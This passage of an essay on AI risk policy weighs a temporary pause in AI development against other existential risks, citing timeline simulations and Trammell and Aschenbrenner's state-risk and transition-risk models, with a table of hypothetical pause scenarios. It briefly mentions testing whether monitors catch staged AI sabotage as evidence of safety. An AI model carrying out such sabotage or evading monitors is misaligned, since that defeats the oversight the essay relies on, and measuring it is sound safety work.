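- the period over which they will tolerate it
- the evidence that would show whether the risk is below that level
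- what happens to the risk when the measure ends.

NASA's asteroid search targets included a date and evidence that anyone could check, but not a tolerated chance of impact. The AI developers' frameworks specify a harm and some evidence but no period. The period is the easiest of these to forget, because a measure often looks most successful just before it ends.

### A temporary pause in AI development

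The argument for a pause, which Lifland and colleagues support, is that it gives people more time to make AI safe. In the simulation of whether catastrophe or a solution to alignment comes first, inventing dangerous AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues for judging such delays by total existential risk, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe over time from AI and other dangers.

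The case against delay is based on those other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish "state risk", which comes from existing technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing new technology. A world with nuclear weapons faces a state risk every year. If better technology would eventually remove that risk, reaching it sooner means fewer dangerous years. In one of their examples, skipping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. Stopping development for ever makes catastrophe certain, because the yearly risk never falls to zero.

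Developing technology faster can raise or lower transition risk. Suppose researchers develop new technology twice as fast, which halves the length of the dangerous period. If the yearly risk during that period doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because there is too little time for testing, the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace, however fast other technology advances. Speeding up the technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Whether a pause helps therefore depends largely on whether safety research can continue without more capable models to study.

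In the abstract of a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is evidence against halting technology in general. It is weaker evidence against pausing the most advanced AI while work on vaccines and other protective technology continues, because they accept in the 2024 paper that well-targeted measures can do better than speeding up or slowing down everything.

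Whether a three-year pause in AI development looks worthwhile can depend on the period over which risk is measured. Suppose companies are about to build superhuman AI, with a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe soon afterwards. Other dangers add 0.2% a year until the AI is built, and if it turns out to be safe, it ends them.

| Scenario | Catastrophe within three years | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
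| No pause | 10% | 10% |
| Pause, and safety research halves the danger from AI | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Pause, and nothing else changes | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Pause, and reckless developers catch up, raising the danger to 15% | 0.6% | 15.5% |

The pause is a great success in every case if only its three years count, but over all time it helps only if it brings the danger from AI below about 9.5%. A pause that only delayed AI would still have some value, because everyone would have lived up to three years longer if the catastrophe came. The objection about other dangers also assumes that safe AI would end them. If it wouldn't, people would face those dangers with or without a pause.

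A government could set a full criterion for this pause by tolerating at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, from any cause, between the start of the pause and ten years after its end. The three years of waiting would account for 0.6 percentage points of that, so the danger from AI would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4% before development could resume. Halving the danger to 5% would be an improvement but would not meet the criterion.

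The evidence would be hard to get. Records of computing power could show that developers had stopped training larger models, but not that the pause had worked. For that, developers would need results such as how often their monitors caught staged sabotage, and an outside body would have to judge whether those results supported a figure as low as 0.4%. Likewise, a company that pauses releases to let its safety work catch up needs to decide in advance how it will know when it has.

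The government would also have to decide what to do if the evidence were still insufficient after three years. Resuming on schedule would bring back most of the danger. If it extended the pause, the other dangers would add another 0.2 percentage points of risk each year and reach the 1% limit on their own after about five years. The government would then have to reduce those dangers directly or admit that it was tolerating more risk than it had promised.
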